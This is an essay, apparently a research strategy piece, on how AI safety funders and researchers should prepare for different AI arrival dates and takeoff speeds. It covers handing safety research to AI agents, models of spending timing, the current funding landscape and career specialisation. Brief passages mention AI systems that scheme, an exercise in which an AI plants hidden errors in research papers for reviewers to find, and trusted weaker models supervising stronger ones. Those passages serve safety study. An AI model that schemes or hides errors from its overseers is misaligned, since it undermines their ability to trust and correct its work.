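People can leave a task to AI if it has a clear test of success, AI will be able to do it before the results are needed, and it doesn't involve a long series of slow experiments. Comparing many ways to fix a known fault and repeating an experiment on more models both meet these conditions. Carlsmith warns that people may waste time on work that a slightly better AI would make much easier. For example, a researcher could spend 2027 adjusting one fix for flattery in today's models, while AI agents can try 150 fixes in two days.

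Agents need benchmarks to work against before they can start fixing a fault, and a newly discovered fault has none. When Chen and colleagues let agents work against only one benchmark, the improvements didn't carry over to other tests. Each fault therefore needs several different benchmarks, plus at least one that the agents never see. People also have to replace benchmarks as models improve and the old ones become too easy.

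Good data on how people do safety research are scarce, because the field is young and has few experts. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking the notes, meeting records and code from a finished project, asking an AI to continue the project from partway through, and comparing its choices with what the researchers did. Records of failed ideas would be especially useful, since the AI agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were bad at abandoning them. Saving these records takes little effort now, but nobody could recreate them during a takeoff.

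People also need practice in judging AI's work. In one exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose, an AI hides errors in a collection of research papers and a team tries to find them with the help of other AI systems. Another uses questions that experts can answer but beginners can't. If a checking method lets beginners reach the experts' answers, it may also help experts judge research beyond their ability. If it doesn't, developers will know not to depend on it.

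Slow experiments should also start early, because adding AI researchers can't speed them up much. One example is a test of whether Chen and colleagues' fixes survive long further training on other tasks, which they didn't run. Developers could also decide in advance what share of compute safety research will get. In the formula, raising that share from 1% to 5% adds as much labour as making the period five times as long, and a company can raise its share without its rivals' agreement.

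### When preparation pays off

Preparation makes the largest proportional difference if takeoff is fast. Suppose developers without ready-made tests and data need six weeks to set them up. They would lose 4% of their AI labour in a three-year period, but 69% in a two-month period. At a 5% share, the two-month loss would leave about 256 researcher-years instead of 833. If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's models, and only AI labour counts, having everything ready is about 30 times as valuable in the two-month period as in the three-year one.

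If AI arrives early and takeoff is fast, preparation is therefore valuable, but the plan to hand over safety research may still fail. Forethought expects that if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, there will be little time to use human-level AI labour under human control. Two months might be enough to fix many known faults, but not to complete a long series of experiments or settle a disagreement about what the results mean. Work that needs longer has to be finished beforehand or wait for a pause.

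The plan works best if advanced AI arrives soon and then improves gradually. The tests and records of 2026 would still be relevant, and people would have time to find mistakes in the AI's research before relying on it for much stronger systems. Carlsmith also thinks that the first AI systems able to do expert research are less likely to be schemers if they arrive soon, because they will probably resemble current models, which he doubts are scheming.

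If AI arrives late and takeoff is fast, many of today's benchmarks will be out of date. Keeping them current would mean updating them for years without knowing when takeoff would begin. Research records and experience of checking AI's work should last better. Developers would still have little time once takeoff began, and Forethought points out that many safety methods use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones, which works less well when capability rises quickly.

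If advanced AI arrives late and improves gradually, AI systems can do the most safety work and there is the least need to prepare now. Companies and governments would have years to build tests after AI systems became as good at research as humans, and could use those systems to help. Putting off experimental work until then would lose little, provided that the field still had enough experts to judge the results.

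## Spreading money and people across arrival dates

Training new researchers does the most good if advanced AI arrives late, while a company's safeguards do the most good if AI arrives early. A funder can pay for both, so its projects need to cover the range of arrival dates together, not individually.

### A robust mix can beat a robust project

Suppose a funder can choose between three projects. Project A does best if AI arrives early, B does best if AI arrives late, and C does equally well in both cases. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last row shows an even split of the money between A and B.

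| | Early arrival | Late arrival | Expected value at a 30% chance of early arrival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 6.6 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Half A, half B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The mix achieves more than C at both dates, although C looks like the robust choice. A funder who judged projects one at a time might reject A and B because each does badly at one of the dates, and would then achieve less whenever AI arrived.

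With a 30% chance of early arrival, B alone has the highest expected value. Hedging with an even mix of A and B lowers expected value by 1.1 but cuts the largest regret from 9 to 4.5. The loss in expected value depends on the forecast, and it disappears at a 44% chance of early arrival, when A, B and the mix are all worth 5.5.

These numbers assume that half the money buys half the result. The first money spent on a project often does the most good, which makes spreading money more attractive. If results rise with the square root of spending, half the money achieves 71% of the result, and the mix is worth 7.8 at either date. The mix then has the highest expected value as well as the smallest regret. But some projects need a minimum amount of money. Half the money needed to design a secure chip might produce no chip, and if A and B both needed a minimum amount like this, C would be the better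 choice.

### How quickly a safety fund should spend

Funders also have to decide how much to spend now and how much to save. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money meant for AI safety. The funder can buy research, which includes trained researchers as well as technical knowledge, or influence over how companies and governments develop AI. Any money it doesn't spend grows. With the authors' best guesses for research, the model is

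$$\dot M=rM-x_R-x_I,\qquad \dot R=x_R^{0.3}-0.03R$$

Here $M$ is the fund, $r$ is its growth rate, $x_R$ and $x_I$ are yearly spending on research and influence, and $R$ is the stock of useful research. The exponent 0.3 means that doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. About 3% of existing research becomes useless each year. Influence loses half its value in under three years as other companies become important, and it gets more expensive as more people compete for it.

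Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, $S$. The chance of success if AGI arrives at that moment follows an S-shaped curve:

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}}$$

When preparation is at $S_0$, the chance of success is 50%, and $l$ sets how steep the curve is. A little more preparation helps a lot in the middle of the curve but barely helps at the flat bottom or top. The best spending schedule gives the highest chance of success averaged over all possible arrival dates, with a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless.

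The next table gives the average share of the fund that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures are approximate because Cook and Corlouer's text gives slightly different ones in places.

| Difficulty (chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022) | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
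| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

Because the curve is S-shaped, the difficulty of the problem has opposite effects on how quickly to spend, depending on when AI arrives. When the problem is hard and AI is close, the funder has to spend quickly because it won't get another chance. If AI is far away, spending quickly on a hard problem would leave the world near the flat bottom of the curve, so the funder does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

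Actual spending at the time was at most about 3% of capital a year. The best schedules raised the chance of success by between 1.6% (hard problem, 2050) and 39% (medium problem, 2030) compared with spending a constant 4% of capital a year. For the central case of medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the paper's table lists a gain of 15%, but its discussion gives about 30%. Compared with a funder who spends exactly what its investments earn, the gain was usually 5 to 15%. These gains are relative, so a 15% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%.

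The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". A month after publication, he ran the model many times with random values for nearly all of them, to find spending schedules that would hold up if his guesses were wrong. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6% a year. When he allowed the rate to change in 2030, the best schedule was about 8% until then and 6% afterwards. These robust rates were also higher than funders' actual rate in 2022, but far below the 25 to 35% that made sense for someone expecting AGI around 2030. Cook ran too few samples to be confident of the exact rates.

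Cook and Corlouer also modeled advance warning, such as a leading company building AGI and holding it back for safety reasons. The chance of success rose by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of its money in the six months after a warning, and by 56% with a year's warning and 20% of the money. Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning made it best to spend more beforehand, perhaps partly because earlier research and influence make last-minute work cheaper in the model.

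### What a better forecast is worth

If the best spending rate depends heavily on the arrival date, funders might want to pay for better forecasts. Cook estimated their value in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule on AI risk interventions?* (2022). He took two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039, found the best spending plan for each, and checked how well each plan did if the other forecast was right. The table gives the chance of success, after the discount.

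| | Early forecast is right | Later forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Plan made for the early forecast | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Plan made for the later forecast | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who wrongly expects AI to arrive late gains 20% by learning the truth and changing plans. One who wrongly expects it to arrive early gains 35%, because they would otherwise have spent money they need later. The essay's opening summary instead gives the larger gain for learning that AI is close, but Cook's detailed analysis matches the figures in the table.

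Of these two plans, the early one has the higher expected value only if the early forecast has more than a 56% chance of being right. The later plan also has the smaller worst-case regret, 0.035 against 0.045. So a funder who thinks the two forecasts are equally likely should lean slightly towards the later plan, at least on Cook's inputs.

Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in early arrival changes the best schedule very little, and adjusting it for shifts of less than 10 percentage points gains almost nothing. A funder with broad timelines, such as Ord's, can therefore ignore most monthly news about AI progress. But Lifland and colleagues' November revision was large enough to justify a new plan for anyone who believes it.

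### Much lower rates from simpler models

Michael Dickens, a donor who writes about when to give, reached much lower spending rates a year earlier in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021). In his model, preventing extinction requires an unknown amount of safety research, and donors decide once a decade how much to buy. They should spend at most about 3% of their money a year if the median arrival date is 2050, 5% a year for the first decade if it is ten years away, and nothing for 50 years if it is a century away.

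The main reason for the difference is probably that Dickens counts money left over after AGI as valuable, while Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success. An early draft of Dickens's model, which also ignored leftover money, had far higher spending each decade, sometimes the whole budget at once. So someone who thinks philanthropy will still matter after AGI should spend more slowly, but there is no reason to keep any money if it will be useless by then because everyone will be either rich or dead.

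Dickens later took the second view when he was deciding what to do with his own savings. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) assumes that his money stops mattering after AGI and that, if he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then. If AGI were equally likely to come in five or ten years, he would set aside half his savings for each case. He would give away 20% of the first half each year for five years and 10% of the second half each year for ten. That adds up to 15% of his original savings in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a realistic spread of dates around a median of seven years, he should start at about 20% and then give less each year.

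This is a good rule for people who don't want to estimate 40 inputs, but it leaves out investment returns. One reader thought funds specialising in AI companies might return 50 to 100% a year, which would make saving much more attractive. Dickens, who usually assumes 5% after inflation, replied that a few years of excellent returns are not a good reason to expect more.

### When several funders share the work

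Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, thought Cook and Corlouer's approach was largely right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but he thought their model had mistakes serious enough to make its numbers unreliable. For example, Cook and Corlouer wanted research to become harder to buy after a warning, so they lowered the exponent on spending from 0.3 to 0.05. Whether this works depends on the units. If a funder spends \$100 million and counts in millions, research falls from $100^{0.3}=4.0$ to $100^{0.05}=1.3$, but if it counts in billions, research rises from $0.1^{0.3}=0.5$ to $0.1^{0.05}=0.9$.

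Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning and count in millions, so they avoid the problem. His runs with random inputs also avoid it, because they use the same exponent before and after the warning. But the 36% and 56% gains from advance warning are unreliable.

Trammell's other, more fundamental objection is that each real funder controls only part of the budget and responds to what the others do. In the simplest cases in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021), patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient funders spend nothing later. The patient ones can save because they know the impatient ones will pay for the early work. By this reasoning, a small donor who agrees with Cook and Corlouer that the whole field should spend 10% a year might still do best to save everything if a larger funder is already spending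 faster than that.

Cook thought the single-funder assumption was close enough for AI safety, but it was more accurate in 2022 than it is now. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists best guesses for 11 funders that total roughly \$550 million in 2025 and \$1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. The share from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), falls from nearly three-quarters to a little over half. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, may give \$250 million in 2026.

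### How funding has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer's model starts with a fund of \$4 billion, roughly 15% of all the money they thought effective altruists had. More than half of that money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, soon collapsed, which eliminated a large source of planned funding, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*. Halving the fund in the model lowers the chance of success from 0.317 to 0.219.

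Other money has since more than replaced what FTX would have given. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from \$168 million in 2024 to \$351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass \$1 billion in 2026. It committed \$352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, \$160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

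It's hard to tell whether funders now spend as quickly as Cook and Corlouer recommended, because the recommended rates are shares of capital and nobody knows how much future donors will give to AI safety. Spending of \$1.8 billion a year is within the recommended range of 5 to 35% if total capital is between about \$5 billion and \$36 billion. If employees of AI companies eventually give much more than \$36 billion, the field is still spending more slowly than Cook and Corlouer recommended.

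Spending faster also helps only if there are good ways to use the money. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* lists beliefs that would lead Cook to recommend slower spending, including that there are few good opportunities now. Coefficient Giving, however, reports that it has more promising projects than people to work on them. Its main limit is its own staff's time. It has shortened its investigations and now usually needs only one person besides the main investigator to approve a grant. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved \$10 million to help him set up an institute. Faster decisions probably mean more bad grants, which is a reasonable tradeoff if AI arrives early but less so if it doesn't.

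### Saving for the takeoff itself

Some people think funders should save nearly everything until AI systems can do the work. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss why most philanthropic money might do more good during an intelligence explosion than before it. They think money invested in AI could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold. AI labour would also remove the need to hire.

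In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports MacAskill's estimate that a large donor might give only 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. She thinks 30 to 50% would be better, mainly because most future donors already own shares in AI companies. A donor with \$1 billion today might provide half of a year's funding. If every AI investment grows tenfold, that donor will have \$10 billion, but others might be giving \$1 trillion a year, so its share would be 1%. She was writing for Manifund, a grantmaking platform that benefits if donors give sooner, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

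She also points out that new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust. MacAskill has a similar doubt about his own argument. Learning to give away money well may take a series of real attempts, each of which has to finish before the next can start, and no amount of AI labour could speed that up much.

The disagreement is partly about what the money is for. A commenter on Carol N's essay notes that MacAskill cares more than most about how good the future will be if humanity survives, and a donor may find it easier to influence that once the explosion has begun. Money meant to prevent an AI takeover has to be spent sooner. If takeoff lasts two months, a donor that has saved 95% of its budget will have only those two months to spend it, when mistakes would be most dangerous. Saving nearly everything therefore makes sense only for a donor that is fairly confident of a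 slow takeoff.

### Specialising by position and career stage

A funder can split its budget, but most people can't do two jobs at once. Delaney (2026) argues in *What timelines to act on* that people should specialise in different arrival dates even if they all agree on the forecast. Staff at frontier developers and people in key government jobs should concentrate on very early arrival, and secondary-school pupils on later dates.

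In this invented example, an employee at an AI company can do 10 units of good by preparing for advanced AI to arrive early, or 6 by preparing for it to arrive late. A pupil can do nothing for early arrival but 6 units for late. If both divide their time evenly, they achieve 5 units for early arrival and 6 for late. If the employee works only on early arrival and the pupil only on late, they achieve 10 and 6. Specialising doubles the early total without reducing the late one, and their combined work is robust to the arrival date even though neither person's work is robust on its own.

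Delaney suggests that the field as a whole aim for roughly the 30th percentile of the forecast, the date by which advanced AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. That is about 2033 on Ord's forecast and before 2028 on Lifland and colleagues'. This works better as an average across the field than as advice to each person, because if everyone aimed at 2033, nobody would prepare for 2028 or 2045. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and agrees that people should in principle weigh their impact at every possible date.

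He leans early partly because fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI arrives soon, which Cotton-Barratt's formula accounts for, and because planners can foresee an early arrival more clearly. The reasons to lean late are that many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later, and that a future US government may be more willing to regulate AI than the present one.

Two of his arguments depend on how dangerous AI is overall. If the total risk is low, most of it probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, when people are least prepared, so work should focus on early arrival. But if disaster is very likely, people may have a real chance only if AI arrives late, so they should prepare for late arrival.

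Cook and Corlouer's model contains a version of the second argument, but saving for late arrival while expecting AI soon was best only occasionally. It was best, for example, when the chance of success was very low but a few decades of preparation could reach the steep part of the curve, and other catastrophes were unlikely. Even a funder that expects AGI around 2050 should spend fast now if success needs influence that research can't replace, and that influence quickly fades or becomes expensive.

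### Urgent work now, slow work later

One reader of Delaney's essay argues that everyone should start with the work needed if AI comes soon, because that work has to happen now, while work for a late arrival can be put off with little loss. People can turn to the later work if there turns out to be time. Delaney makes a similar point, that it is easier to change from short plans to long ones than the reverse.

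The rule holds for work that people can finish quickly whenever they start. A team that can write safety tests in three months has no reason to write tests for 2040 now. But Forethought warns that some long-term work suffers if people postpone it, and Delaney makes an exception for community building, which nobody can rush at the end.

The harm from a delay depends on the kind of work. On Ord's forecast, a seven-year project has a 71% chance of finishing before transformative AI if it starts now, and a 50% chance if it starts in five years. This loss is real but not disastrous, especially as the people involved could do urgent work during those five years. Delay does far more harm to work that compounds. A field that begins with one founder and grows by 50% a year would have 58 people in ten years if the founder started now, but only 8 if the founder waited five years.

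Doing urgent work first also risks postponing slow work until it is too late to start. If forecasters in 2031 still give a 20% chance of advanced AI within five years, the argument for putting urgent work first will be as strong as it is today. Reserving a fixed share of money or staff for slow work would prevent repeated postponement. A funder might spend a quarter of each year's budget on projects that need at least five years, whatever the latest forecast.

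### How people divide their effort now

Ord thinks most of the world does far too little to prepare for early arrival. In the Forethought essay, he says people who already work on AI safety are hedging strongly against it, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it. He hears many more appeals for work on very early arrival than for work on late arrival. But he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing, and urgent appeals may be a poor guide to how people spend their time.

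Counts of staff or grants by subject don't show how much effort goes towards each arrival date. An interpretability researcher might be preparing for 2028 or for 2045, and a grant to train students helps mainly if AI arrives late, even if the funder made it with early arrival in mind. Delaney would like someone to analyse how effort is split between dates. A commenter on his essay proposes a table that roughly rates each action as high, medium or low for each arrival date, which would also help to find actions that do well across all dates. Funders could help by recording how long they expect each grant to take to produce results.

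Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has a team led by Claire Zabel that looks for projects that would help if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Its other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across arrival dates. The head of its AI safety grantmaking says most of the work would be worth doing even if AI arrived late. This looks more like a hedge than an all-out bet on early arrival, though it doesn't show how much money goes to each arrival date.

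A new donor should consider how the whole field currently divides its money, not just how to divide its own. Suppose the field spends 8 units on project A and 2 on project B, and a new donor with 3 units wants the field's totals to be even. It should give all 3 to B, which brings the totals to 8 and 5. Splitting its own money evenly would bring them to 9.5 and 3.5. So if Ord is right about the field, even a donor who expects AI fairly soon may do the most good by funding work that takes ten years.
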